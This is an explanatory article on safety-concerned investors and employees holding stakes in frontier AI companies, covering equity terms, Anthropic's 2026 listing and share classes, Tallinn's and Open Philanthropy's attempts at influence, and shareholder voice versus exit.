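# What follows when people concerned about AI safety own shares in, or work for, frontier AI companies

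## Who concerned about AI safety holds stakes in AI companies, and on what terms?

Frontier AI companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, build the most capable general-purpose AI systems. From early on, some of their funders and many of their staff have believed that advanced AI could cause severe harm, even human extinction. Jaan Tallinn, the Estonian programmer who co-founded Skype, is the clearest example. He helped found two organisations that study threats to humanity, and told CNBC in 2020 that he saw a one-in-six chance of humanity not surviving the century. A year later he led the first big investment in Anthropic, according to NDTV Profit's *This 'AI Doomer' Warned Of Threat To Humanity*.

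A *safety-minded holder* is any person or funder who gives high priority to reducing severe risks from AI and who owns a stake in, or works for, a company building frontier AI. Examples include a billionaire who owns one percent of a company and a junior researcher whose shares vest in two years.

Some of the people who worry about AI safety also build AI, partly because the two groups came out of the same circles. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, left OpenAI over its approach to safety, and Tallinn got to know him through effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence to work out where money and careers do the most good. Motives for holding a stake vary a lot. In Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups*, Tallinn said he wanted to "displace money that doesn't care". A researcher who joins a laboratory for the work may hold shares only because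 start-ups pay people that way. For years most of this wealth existed only on paper. Holders began to be able to spend it or give it away on a large scale on 19 November 2026, when Anthropic's shares started trading on the Nasdaq.

### Routes to a stake

*Equity* is ownership in a company, either as shares or as rights to acquire shares later. People get it in five main ways, each with different terms.

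| Route | Money | Votes | Board access | Information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early investment | Preferred stock, which usually gets paid before common stock if the company is sold or wound up | Usually some, often with a veto over a few large changes | Sometimes, for the lead investor | Often accounts and reports, by contract |
| Founding | A large block of common stock | Often more votes than the block alone would give | Usually a seat | Nearly everything |
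| Pay in shares | Common stock, arriving over years | Few or none | None | Whatever the job brings, under a duty of confidence |
| A foundation's holding | Whatever the shares it bought or received are worth | As the shares carry, unless the donor keeps them | Rare, though OpenAI's foundation controls that company | Varies |
| Buying listed stock | Changes in price, and any dividends | Usually one per share | None | What the company publishes |

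These are start-up customs more than legal rules, and almost everything in the first row is negotiable. An investor who leads a funding round can ask for a board seat, or to be a *board observer*, who attends meetings and reads the board papers but has no vote. Larger investors also tend to get *information rights*, a contractual claim to accounts and other company information. A small investor in the same round may get none of these. Many of these contracts lapse when the company lists on a stock exchange, and early investors then get the same quarterly filings as everyone else.

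Voting rights can be entirely separate from ownership of shares. At Anthropic's listing, seven technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, paid about $26.0 billion for what Anthropic (2026) calls Class N stock. This class has no ordinary votes, according to Financial Express, which cites the prospectus (the document a company must file before selling shares to the public). Dario Amodei gave a small part of his holding, 4.6 million shares, to donor-advised funds, which are charitable accounts that take assets irrevocably and let the donor recommend grants. He no longer owns those shares but still votes them by proxy, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*.

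Who sells the shares also matters. In a *primary purchase*, the buyer gets new shares and the company gets the money. In a *secondary purchase*, the buyer gets existing shares from another holder, and the company gets nothing. Tallinn's investment in 2021 was primary. A saver who buys Anthropic stock on Nasdaq today makes a secondary purchase, as does everyone whose pension fund tracks an index that includes Anthropic. People who "own a stake" therefore include both investors who financed a laboratory when few others would and people who simply have a retirement account. Arguments about the ethics of such stakes can easily go wrong when they treat these as the same act.

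### Vesting, options, tender offers and lock-ups

Employees rarely get their shares outright. Promised shares *vest*, or become the employee's own, over a set period, commonly four years with nothing vesting in the first twelve months. The company may grant an option, which is the right to buy a share later at roughly its value on the day of the grant, so the option is worth only what the share has gained since. It may instead grant a restricted stock unit, which is a share it hands over at vesting without charge. In both cases, an employee who leaves normally forfeits whatever has not vested.

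Vested shares in a private company are still hard to sell. Before its listing, Anthropic warned shareholders that it would treat any sale without its approval as void, according to *Anthropic IPO*, a page by the share broker Forge. Private companies therefore sometimes hold a *tender offer*, in which shareholders can sell some of their shares at a set price. The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month* describes one from May 2025, in which Anthropic offered to buy shares from current and former staff with at least two years' service. Each person could sell up to 20% of their holding, for at most $2 million, at a price that valued the company at $61.5 billion.

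When a company lists, insiders enter a *lock-up*, a period in which they may not sell their shares. According to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), Anthropic's lock-up lasts 180 days for most existing holders and 365 days for the co-founders and anyone who owns more than 0.5% of the company. But about 3.6 billion shares, roughly three times the number in the public offering, can be sold sooner, and staff other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings from the first day.

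For example, a hypothetical engineer joined exactly three years before the listing, with options to buy 40,000 shares at $3 each, vesting at 10,000 a year.

- After two years 20,000 options have vested. A tender offer lets her sell a fifth of them, 4,000 shares, at $15. She clears $12 on each, or $48,000.
- By the listing another 10,000 have vested, so she has 26,000. If the 10% rule counts vested shares only, she can sell 2,600 on the first day. At the offer price of $83, less her $3, that brings $208,000.
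- The other 23,400 may stay locked until the middle of May 2027. On paper they are worth $1.87 million after the cost of exercise.
- Her last 10,000 options need one more year. They are worth $800,000 on paper, and if she resigns tomorrow she loses them.

By the time the company lists, she has received about $250,000 before tax. More than ten times that amount still depends on the share price, and much of it also depends on her staying in the job.

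### The main holders

Tallinn led Anthropic's Series A, its first large funding round, in May 2021. Notice's *Anthropic Report* (2024), using figures from a data vendor, lists the round as 48.6 million shares at $2.5656 each, or $124.6 million. PitchBook valued the company at about $461 million at the time, a figure NDTV Profit repeats, while Äripäev's *Jaan Tallinna rahaga AI-firma väärtus kasvas 183 miljardini* (2025) gives $623 million. By either valuation, investors in the round bought a fifth of the company or somewhat more.

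That fraction has since shrunk through dilution, which happens when a company issues new shares and existing holders, with the same number of shares as before, own a smaller part of the whole. Anthropic split its stock ten for one in September 2026. If the Series A shares convert as the later ones do, the entire round now amounts to about 486 million shares. That is less than 3% of the roughly 16.9 billion that Lichtenberg estimates from the prospectus, counting everything that could turn into a share.

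Tallinn's share of Anthropic is known only by estimate. Ámbito's *De alertar sobre los peligros de la IA a amasar una fortuna* reports that he invested $60 million across the Series A and the 2022 Series B, and held 1.15% after the May 2026 funding round. That stake would have been worth about $21 billion at the first trade on Nasdaq. NDTV Profit reports that his exact holding is not public, and Tallinn told Äripäev only that several rounds had substantially diluted the stake of his investment firm, Metaplanet. If 1.15% is about right, he owns nearly as much of Anthropic as one of its founders does, and the year-long lock-up applies to him too.

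Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, took part in the same round. NDTV Profit reports that he invested through Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), the grantmaker that he and his wife, Cari Tuna, fund. An Associated Press story on KSL describes the stake as the couple's own. It cites their spokesperson, who told *The New York Times* that they moved it into an undisclosed nonprofit in 2025 to avoid profiting personally. The spokesperson's account seems safer to rely on. Anthropic's announcement of the round also named as an investor the Center for Emerging Risk Research, a nonprofit funder that later became Polaris Ventures and then Macroscopic Ventures. Neither stake's size is documented.

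FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange, once held roughly 8% of Anthropic. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was among the largest backers of effective altruism before he went to prison for fraud. The bankruptcy estate sold the shares to institutional buyers in 2024. *Anthropic's S-1*, by Augment, a vendor that holds Anthropic stock, puts the proceeds at $884 million, but that figure matches only the first of two sales, and press reports at the time put the total at about $1.3 billion. Shares sold in bankruptcy go to whoever pays the best price, and the buyer need not share the previous holder's values.

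The best figures are for Anthropic's seven co-founders, because a prospectus has to list such holdings. In September 2026 each had about 240 million shares, or around 1.4% of the company. Together they had about 10%, but a special share gives them 50.1% of the general shareholder vote. *Here's who's getting the richest from Anthropic's $81 billion IPO* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) values each stake at about $20 billion after the listing, at a price of $85 a share. All seven have pledged to give away 80%, though the pledge is not legally binding. Benjamin Mann has been at Anthropic since its founding but falls outside the prospectus's definition of a co-founder, and his stake is undisclosed.

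Less is known about everyone below that level. Anthropic has about 5,300 employees, and the Associated Press reports that many of them cannot sell or give away most of their shares until the spring of 2027. There is no public total for what employees own, and no count of how many consider AI risk one of their main concerns. It would be wrong to assume that all of them do. Anthropic had some 800 staff in May 2025 and has hired most of its people since it became a commercial success, and presumably some joined because of that success.

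OpenAI's staff also own equity. When the company restructured in October 2025, it said that current and former employees and outside investors together held 47%, but gave no separate figure for staff. Later fundraising will have changed the proportions.

Unnamed people told the *Financial Times* that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, was an early private investor in Anthropic. The report, which Jones relays in *Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind’s CEO and founder, was also an early Anthropic investor*, does not give the size of the stake. If it is accurate, Hassabis has a personal interest in a rival's success.

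DeepMind's safety researchers are in a milder version of the same position. Google bought DeepMind in 2014 for reportedly about $400 million, and staff there now receive stock in Google's parent, Alphabet. That stock is publicly traded, so they can sell vested shares without waiting for a tender offer. Its price also depends heavily on advertising and cloud computing, so one lab's fortunes affect it much less than they would affect Anthropic's. But Google owns a stake in Anthropic worth more than $100 billion, so a DeepMind researcher with Alphabet shares indirectly owns a small part of Anthropic. The total holdings of DeepMind's safety staff are not public either.

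### Anthropic's listing

Anthropic priced its shares at $83 on 18 November 2026, and they began trading the next day under the symbol ANT. Including the underwriters' extra allotment, the offering totaled 1.127 billion shares worth about $93.5 billion, making it the largest on record. The company received $91.6 billion of this from selling new shares, while existing holders sold only 23.6 million shares. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that each of the seven co-founders sold about 3.38 million shares for some $280 million. Together, these sales account for all the existing shares sold, so Tallinn and the other early investors sold none in the offering itself.

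Two valuations circulate, and both are correct. At $83 Anthropic was worth about $1.1 trillion counting the shares that exist, and about $1.5 trillion "fully diluted", which adds the shares that options, convertible notes and the like could create. The price has moved a great deal since:

| Date (2026) | Price per share |
|---|---|
| 18 November, offer | $83.00 |
| 19 November, first trade | $111.50 |
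| 19 November, close | about $97.17 |
| 25 November, low | $73.85 |
| 4 December, close | $126.00 |

The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* gives the first-day prices. A German market report, *Anthropic Aktie* (2026), gives the later prices and puts the company's value on 4 December at about $1.66 trillion. That figure is consistent with the narrower count of shares, so it should be compared with the $1.1 trillion value at the offer. The hypothetical engineer's 23,400 locked shares would have gained about $1.2 million between the low and the close nine days later.

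Lock-ups on share sales end early for some people. MarketBeat's *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Shares Climb 4.1%* reports that Krishna Rao, the chief financial officer, sold 830,000 shares for about $75 million on 27 November, eight days after trading began. It gives 15 December as the expected date of a further lock-up release.

OpenAI has not gone public. Its president, Greg Brockman, said in November that he thought it would be ready to do so in 2027, according to The Standard's *OpenAI, ready to IPO in 2027, now counts majority of sales* (2026). Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic began trading after biggest IPO* also reports no plan to list before then, and neither article mentions a public filing. OpenAI had meant to list in 2026. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, attributes the delay to safety concerns, according to Business Today's *Anthropic IPO*, but he gave that explanation while OpenAI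 was also hurrying to raise private money. For now, OpenAI's safety-minded staff can mostly sell their equity only when the company arranges it, as was the case for Anthropic's a year ago.

Besides its financial value, a stake may give its holder influence over what the company does, or only the feeling of influence. Insiders learn things that outsiders badly want to know, but have often promised not to repeat them. People whose savings rise with one company's share price may come to judge its risks more leniently without noticing. Investors' capital and employees' labour may also help the company grow faster. Organisations that study and criticise AI companies may have more and more donors and former colleagues who own part of those companies.

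## Can an outside investor concerned about safety influence an AI company?

An investor who dislikes what a company is doing can argue or vote for change, or can sell the shares or refuse to buy more. The economist Albert Hirschman named the first response *voice* and the second *exit* in 1970. Some kinds of voice rest on a contract or company law, while others depend on a founder's willingness to listen.

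| Means | When it has force | When it lapses |
|---|---|---|
| Board seat | The board must approve the decision and the other directors disagree among themselves | An acquirer replaces the board, or the right to name a director ends at listing |
| Observer's seat | The directors want the observer's opinion | The contract ends, often at listing |
| Contractual veto | The company wants to do something on the veto's list, such as sell itself | The company lists, or dilution takes away the investor's majority of the relevant shares |
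| Informal access to founders | The founders respect the investor or want an introduction | The founders lose interest |
| Shareholder proposal | The company is listed and no one person controls the votes | After each vote, when the work starts again |
| Threat to sell, or to refuse the next round | Money is scarce, or other investors follow this one's lead | Other investors are queuing to buy |

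A board seat is formally the strongest of these, because directors hire and fire the chief executive. But on a board of five, the other four directors can outvote an investor's nominee, and directors have a legal duty to serve the company, whoever nominated them. Board observers have even less power because they cannot vote. Microsoft, then OpenAI's largest backer, obtained an observer's seat there in late 2023 and gave it up in July 2024, while competition regulators were examining the partnership.

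Vetoes usually cover changes to the company's legal and financial structure, such as a sale, a new charter, or shares that rank ahead of the existing ones. They don't normally cover the training or release of a new AI model. An investor can also lose a veto without selling any shares. Suppose she holds 60 of a company's 100 preferred shares, and the charter requires a majority of the preferred shares to approve any sale, so she can block a sale alone. If the company then sells 400 new preferred shares to other people, she holds 60 out of 500, or 12%. Unless she negotiated a separate vote for her own round, she can no longer block a sale alone.

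### Tallinn at DeepMind and Anthropic

Tallinn has tried most of these methods. He was an early investor in DeepMind, which started in London in 2010, and sat on its board, according to Semafor and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a Cambridge research centre. A director can vote and see the board's papers, but how Tallinn used these powers is not public. He lost them when Google bought the company in 2014. DeepMind's founders reportedly got Google to promise an ethics board as part of the deal. Google never published the ethics board's membership, and in 2021 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Google had rejected DeepMind's long-standing request for more independence.

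Tallinn hoped to steer AI development towards safety, as well as to displace money from investors who cared less about it. By 2023 he had put more than $100 million into more than 100 start-ups. An investor can displace other money without doing anything further after investing, because a founder whose backers worry about safety has fewer backers demanding quick returns.

Tallinn led Anthropic's Series A but did not take a board seat. He told Semafor that he had argued for Luke Muehlhauser, a former head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute who by then worked at Open Philanthropy, because he wanted someone who would represent his worries. Muehlhauser joined the board and stayed until 2024. Tallinn had doubts about the investment when he made it. He liked the idea of a safety-focused company but thought another competitor might speed up the race.

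In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, which Tallinn co-founded, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Neither Anthropic nor the other laboratories he had funded signed it. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, said the company had a policy of not signing petitions. Tallinn told Semafor the following month that "Plan A failed". He complained that people at the companies were concerned in private but avoided in public any step that would address the problem. He now wanted governments to cap the computing power that anyone could use to train a model.

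The letter was a very demanding test of influence, because a company can refuse to stop work for six months and still listen to an investor on smaller matters. Tallinn said that Anthropic had delayed its chatbot, Claude, for safety reasons, and that it was "way more safety conscious" than any other laboratory he had seen. But Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI partly over safety, so they might well have delayed Claude whoever owned the shares. There is no public evidence that Tallinn got Anthropic to do anything its founders did not already want to do.

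Tallinn has defended his investment by arguing that prominent AI founders have no trouble raising money, and that Anthropic would have found an equivalent sum elsewhere. People still dispute whether the early money sped Anthropic up. But if Tallinn is right, he also had very little leverage over the founders, since they could have replaced him. He guesses that they chose investors like him to keep the profit motive out of their early strategy, which would mean he contributed mainly by not interfering.

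Tallinn got a more definite result from another company by giving it money. Kahn (2020), in *He's worried A.I. may destroy humanity*, describes Faculty AI, a London firm in which Tallinn's investment company held just under 9%. On top of his investment, Tallinn gave the firm cryptocurrency worth about $434,000 in 2018 and $316,000 in 2020 for research on making AI systems fair, private, robust and explainable. Faculty's chief executive said the gifts had helped it hire several AI safety experts. A 9% shareholder could not have ordered those hires. The roughly $750,000 he gave was a meaningful sum for a small firm but would be negligible for a company the size of Anthropic today.

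Informal access doesn't always require a stake. Before Anthropic existed, Tallinn met regularly with Dario Amodei and others at OpenAI and offered to pay for safety research there. Kahn calls him an early backer of OpenAI, but Semafor reports, in a more detailed account, that he never put money into it.

### The seat that Open Philanthropy bought at OpenAI

OpenAI was a nonprofit in 2017 and had no shares to sell. Open Philanthropy gave it $10 million a year for three years and got a board seat for its executive director, Holden Karnofsky. He and one other director were to oversee OpenAI's safety and governance work. The board did not answer to shareholders, so the seat carried more formal power than an ordinary investor's board seat.

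*OpenAI general support* (Open Philanthropy, 2017) explains the grantmaker's reasoning. OpenAI had asked about funding for safety research, and Open Philanthropy responded with this much larger proposal. It expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership rather than from what the money would pay for. It argued that if AI transformed the world within twenty years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence over the outcome than any group that only studied the risks. It also expected a close relationship to teach it about the field and make safety research more respectable there. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and press for alignment research (work on getting AI systems to do what people intend), analysis of future policy problems, and high-quality basic research.

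The page also discloses that Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, both then researchers at OpenAI, advised Open Philanthropy and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Karnofsky therefore had plenty of informal access before the grant. The grant added a vote and some formal standing, but their effect is hard to separate from that of living with two of the staff.

Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, suspected that OpenAI had gained more from the exchange than Open Philanthropy had. He argued that if the money was not significant to OpenAI, OpenAI must have wanted something else, most obviously an endorsement from a funder known for worrying about AI risk. By his count, the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. Open Philanthropy had noted that OpenAI had significant other sources of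 revenue, and was glad not to be supplying too much of the budget. That was sensible caution for a grantmaker, but it also meant that OpenAI could manage if Open Philanthropy withdrew its support.

The evidence about what followed mostly establishes when events happened. In 2018 OpenAI published a charter promising to stop competing with any safety-conscious project that came close to building human-level AI first, and to start helping it. In 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary and took $1 billion from Microsoft. Around the end of 2020 Dario Amodei and several colleagues left. Karnofsky gave up his seat in 2021, the year Daniela Amodei, by then his wife, co-founded Anthropic.

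Open Philanthropy had planned to ask whether the partnership had concretely changed what OpenAI did. No published account ties a particular decision to Karnofsky's presence. Defenders of the grant say that he made the leadership spend time on safety and governance, and that confidentiality prevents them from giving details. They may be right, but outsiders can't check, as is the case with nearly any board seat. The clearest sign of influence is probably that Helen Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy, followed him onto the board in 2021. She was one of the directors who briefly dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023.

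### FTX's stake at Anthropic

FTX's investment in Anthropic was four times the size of the company's whole Series A but gave FTX almost no say in the company. According to the American Bankruptcy Institute, FTX invested $500 million in 2021. That was most of Anthropic's $580 million Series B, which Bankman-Fried led. Tallinn has said that FTX's shares carried no votes.

FTX's shares in Anthropic had no votes. This became important when FTX collapsed, because whoever bought the shares would get only a financial interest. A forum post, *If FTX is liquidated, who ends up controlling Anthropic?*, raised the possibility that FTX and its sister firm Alameda held more than half of the votes, which would have passed to the buyer.

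When FTX's bankruptcy estate sold its stake in Anthropic, the company had more control over its investor than the investor had over it. CryptoSlate's *Anthropic founders block Saudi Arabia from buying FTX-owned stake* reports that Dario and Daniela Amodei had the right to vet buyers and told the bankers not to sell to Saudi Arabia. A Delaware bankruptcy judge approved the plan to sell in February 2024. The Block's *Judge approves FTX plan to sell $1B stake in AI startup Anthropic* reports that FTX's lawyer told the court the estate was "selling everything and putting the money in the bank".

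The first of the estate's two sales covered two-thirds of the stake, according to Unchained. Blockworks' *FTX to sell $884M of Anthropic shares* lists the main buyers. The largest, a company linked to the Abu Dhabi state fund Mubadala, bought 16 million shares for nearly $500 million, even though the Amodeis could keep another Gulf state out. The trading firm Jane Street bought nearly $100 million worth, and funds run by Fidelity bought about $44 million worth.

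### When does voice work better than exit?

Economists have studied this choice mainly for pollution. *Exit versus Voice* (Broccardo, Hart and Zingales, 2022) models companies that can each be clean or dirty. A dirty company does harm *h*, and becoming clean costs it *d*. Society gains from the change whenever *h* is greater than *d*. Some investors are "socially responsible", meaning they give other people's welfare a weight λ between zero and one, where one means caring about strangers as much as about themselves.

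Suppose the shareholders hold a binding vote on whether their company should become clean. A shareholder who owns a fraction *s* of it would lose *s* × *d*. If she votes as though her vote will decide the matter, she votes for clean when

λ(*h* − *d*) > *s* × *d*

Suppose a clean-up costs a company $10 billion and spares the world $30 billion of harm, a net gain of $20 billion. An investor who owns a millionth of the company loses $10,000. Even if her λ is only one in ten thousand, the net gain to others counts for $2 million in her decision, so she votes yes. Someone who owns 1% of the company loses $100 million, and votes yes only if his λ is above one in two hundred. A large shareholder therefore needs a stronger conscience than a small one to vote for the clean-up. *Exit vs. Voice* (2020), an earlier summary of the work, adds that for the same reason, managers paid in stock options are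 too reluctant to clean up.

A holder like Tallinn, with perhaps 1% of Anthropic and a strong belief that AI could kill everyone, would presumably meet that threshold easily, but he needs a majority. In the model, voice gives the best result for society if most investors care even slightly about others, and achieves nothing if most are purely selfish.

Exit works by pushing down the share price, which gives managers who care about the price a reason to clean up. But cheaper shares attract buyers who don't care about the harm, which partly reverses the fall. If 10% of investors divest, fewer than 10% of companies become clean. Broccardo and colleagues also find that when λ is near the levels measured in experiments, nobody in the model divests unless the harm is extremely large. As some evidence that exit is weak in listed shares, they cite research finding that divestment from South Africa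 under apartheid had no effect on the share prices of South African companies.

In the analysis by Broccardo and colleagues, exit has two advantages that matter here. First, it attracts more publicity, because newspapers can report each famous person who joins a campaign, whereas a shareholder vote makes news twice at most. Second, a review they cite finds that avoiding assets other than listed shares can affect valuations and the cost of capital. A start-up raising money privately is closer to that case, so refusing to join an early round, when few others are willing to invest, could do more than selling the same company's stock on Nasdaq. Refusing still does little if another investor quickly provides the money.

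The result in favour of voice depends on several assumptions:

- The vote binds the company.
- Everyone knows how large the harm is and what it would cost to prevent.
- Most of the votes belong to people who care at least a little about others.
- The shareholders are diversified, so no single company makes up much of their wealth.

Frontier AI companies don't meet most of these conditions. Informed people disagree greatly about how much harm AI will do, and the companies know more about their own systems than any investor does. Broccardo and colleagues accept that voice is infeasible where one person owns most of the votes or the company is private. They also point out that founders who expect shareholders to press them on social issues have a reason to protect themselves from the start, for example with a *dual-class* structure, in which the founders' shares carry extra votes.

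Jeffrey Gordon, a law professor at Columbia, objects to the assumption about diversification in *Corporate Governance, the Depth of Altruism and the Polyphony of Voice* (2021), on the University of Oxford's law blog. An investor with a broad portfolio loses little if one badly behaved company reforms at a cost. But Gordon argues that serious problems run through whole industries, so fixing them would cause losses across the whole portfolio. Investors would need deep altruism to accept those losses, and he thinks that is rare. He adds that socially minded investors want different things, and that many of the funds that cater to them refuse to own the offending companies, so they have no votes there.

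The economists answer part of this by arguing that if shareholders vote on all their companies at once, their losses and the social benefits both grow with the number of companies, so the balance stays the same. This assumes that each extra dollar lost hurts no more than the one before, which is doubtful once the losses are big enough to change how someone lives. Gordon's objection matters in practice for AI because AI companies now make up a large part of the stock market, and a rule that slowed all of them would hurt an ordinary pension.

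Gordon offers a different reason for hope, based on self-interest rather than altruism. Investors who own shares across the whole economy lose money when something damages all of it, so they have a financial reason to press individual companies to reduce that kind of risk. He discusses climate change, financial stability and social stability, but not AI. An AI disaster that damaged the whole economy would be the same kind of risk. But index funds would press AI companies to reduce it only if they believed that the risk was real and that it outweighed what they stood to gain from the AI boom.

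### Engine No. 1 at ExxonMobil

The best-known victory for a tiny shareholder came in May 2021, when Engine No. 1, a new investment firm that owned about 0.02% of ExxonMobil, won three of the twelve seats on the oil company's board. It won them through a *proxy contest*, in which a shareholder nominates rival candidates for the board and asks the other shareholders to vote for them.

Engine No. 1's own shares contributed almost nothing to that result. The votes came from big pension funds and from the largest asset managers, BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, which together held around a fifth of Exxon. Several things made these investors willing to vote against management. Exxon had lost $22 billion in 2020, after years of poor returns. Engine No. 1 argued that the company was wasting shareholders' money by planning badly for a world that would use less oil, and it nominated candidates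 with experience in the energy business. Exxon also had one vote per share and no founder with a controlling block.

The new directors did not change Exxon's main business, and in 2023 the company agreed to buy Pioneer, a large American oil producer, for about $60 billion. The campaign shows that a small shareholder can change a board when the large shareholders are already unhappy with their returns. Investors running a similar campaign about AI safety would probably have to argue that the company's recklessness was losing its investors money, which is hard while the shares are rising.

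### Shareholder proposals on AI

Shareholders of a listed company can also put proposals to a vote at its annual meeting. American securities rules let companies exclude proposals about ordinary business operations, so most proposals are requests for a report. A company may ignore a proposal even if it passes. Gordon still thinks proposals have some use, because bad publicity can affect customers and recruitment.

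Alphabet has faced several shareholder proposals about AI. At its June 2025 meeting, shareholders rejected three that asked for reports on the risks its AI might pose to free speech, public welfare and human rights, according to Bloomberg Law's *Alphabet Rejects Studying AI Risk on Human Rights, Free Speech* (2025). The sponsors were the National Legal and Policy Center, a conservative group; Inspire Investing, a Christian fund manager; and the Shareholder Association for Research & Education, a Canadian organisation that works for responsible investors. This is the mixture of voices Gordon had in mind. TechGraph's *Alphabet Shareholders Reject All 13 Proposals, Re-elect Entire Board* reports that all 13 shareholder proposals at the meeting failed.

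According to Boardroom Alpha's *Alphabet Inc.*, Alphabet's June 2026 ballot included proposals on the board's oversight of AI, AI-generated misinformation, and the company's oversight of the data its AI uses. Alphabet (2026) advised shareholders to vote against every shareholder proposal, and all of them failed. An undated entry from the investor network PRI, *Report on AI data usage oversight at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)*, records 12.37% support for a proposal on AI data, which asked for a yearly report on the risks that improper use of data poses to the company and to public welfare.

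That percentage understates support among other shareholders, because Alphabet's Class B shares carry ten votes each and its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, own most of them. Another proposal on the 2026 ballot asked for one vote per share. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), an analysis by a data vendor, reports that it got 31% of the vote and estimates that it would have got 96% without the Class B votes. If so, the other shareholders cast only about 32% of all votes, and a proposal that the Class B holders oppose can't get more than that even if every other shareholder supports it. By the same arithmetic, the 12.37% for the proposal on AI data would be about 38% of the other shareholders' votes, which is respectable for a proposal that the board opposed, but short of a majority.

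Near-unanimous support for equal voting among outside shareholders has not persuaded Alphabet's founders either. The company's *2023 Annual Meeting of Stockholders* (2023) reports that an equal-voting proposal received 30.8% of the votes for and against. Three years later, both the figure and the share structure were practically the same.

Shareholders have filed AI proposals at the other big technology companies. Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes at Meta, so a proposal there passes only if he wants it to. Microsoft and Amazon have no special class of founders' shares, so a proposal could in principle win at either. Its backers would have to get it onto the ballot and then persuade the big asset managers to vote for it, usually against the board's advice.

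Shareholders now find it harder to get a proposal onto the ballot. Staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American market regulator, used to give an opinion on whether a company could exclude a proposal. Glass Lewis' *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026) counts twelve proposals, on all subjects, that Amazon tried to exclude in 2025. The staff agreed with Amazon about five, the sponsors withdrew three, and four went to a vote. In 2026 there was no such review, and shareholders voted on none of the seven proposals Amazon sought to exclude.

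Anthropic's prospectus warns that buyers of its publicly traded shares cannot change the outcome of a shareholder vote "regardless of how they vote", according to Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live*. Investors who buy stock in Alphabet or Meta hoping to change those companies face the same obstacle.

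## Who controls the votes at Anthropic and OpenAI?

Most companies let their shareholders elect the board, but Anthropic and OpenAI have given most or all of that right to others. Seven founders and a trust choose Anthropic's directors, and a charitable foundation chooses all of OpenAI's. An outside shareholder who cares about safety can own a billion dollars' worth of either company without being able to put anyone on its board.

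### Anthropic's five classes of share

A normal common share carries a vote and a claim on profits. Anthropic separates the two by issuing five classes of shares, which Financial Express and NDTV Profit describe based on the 2026 prospectus.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and others | One per share, together 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
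| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires one | Yes |
| F | Founder LLC, a company of the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote, in a single share | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the board, and generally nothing else | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only | No |

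The *general vote* covers whatever Anthropic puts to all its shareholders, including shareholder proposals and the election of the directors the trust doesn't choose.

Class N shares keep the biggest investors out of that vote. Amazon and Google together own about 28% of Anthropic (Lichtenberg 2026, *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*), all of it in shares without a general vote. They have other kinds of leverage. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner 2026) points out that Anthropic's contracts with its suppliers govern when it can draw on their financing and what happens if it doesn't pay its rent, but adds that having such rights doesn't prove that any supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic.

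Class N shares generally become Class A shares when sold to an unrelated buyer. Judging by the founders' percentages, there are about 7.5 billion Class A shares. If Amazon sold its 1.92 billion shares to the public, every other Class A holder's part of the Class A vote would shrink by about a fifth. The founders would keep their 50.1% because Anthropic recalculates the Class F share's weight for each vote, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic*.

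### How much do the founders own, and how much do they control?

The prospectus lists about 1.70 billion Class A shares for Anthropic's seven co-founders before the listing, and about 1.68 billion after they sold some. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Stock Jumps 38% In Nasdaq Debut After Record $107.3B IPO* puts Amazon's 1.92 billion shares at 14.7% of the company, which implies that about 13.1 billion shares exist. The founders own roughly 13% of existing shares, or about a tenth of the total if everything that could still become a share is included.

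Their votes come from two places:

- The Class F share gives them 50.1% of the general vote.
- Each founder also votes his or her own Class A shares, which are 3.2% of that class. Since Class A has 49.9% of the general vote, that adds 1.6% each, or about 11% for all seven.
- Together that makes about 61%. Everyone else who owns Class A shares has the remaining 39%.

Each founder has one vote inside Founder LLC, and a majority normally decides how to cast the Class F share, so any four of the seven can control it, as Protos notes. Four founders own about 7% of the existing shares. Some decisions need more than a simple majority, according to Libnanews.

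By comparison, Jaan Tallinn's estimated stake is about 188 million shares. If the estimate is right and all of them are Class A, he has about 1.3% of the general vote and could lose even if every outside shareholder voted with him.

Outside shareholders could decide a vote if the founders deadlocked. If no majority forms inside Founder LLC, the Class F share generally follows the split among Class A holders, provided enough of them vote. This rule could matter once a founder leaves, because the remaining six could tie, whereas seven can tie only if someone abstains.

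The Class F share lasts as long as at least three eligible founders remain. With only three left, two would presumably be enough to direct it. If the number stays below three for 90 days in a row, a further 450-day period begins, after which Anthropic takes the share back without payment. Founder control would therefore end about eighteen months after the number fell below three. Dissolving Founder LLC can also end it.

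Class A holders would then decide general matters, though they couldn't change the board quickly. According to a Reuters story on KSL, the board would split into three groups with staggered three-year terms, so only about a third of the seats would come up for election in any year. Companies once adopted staggered boards to slow hostile takeovers, but most large American companies now elect every director annually.

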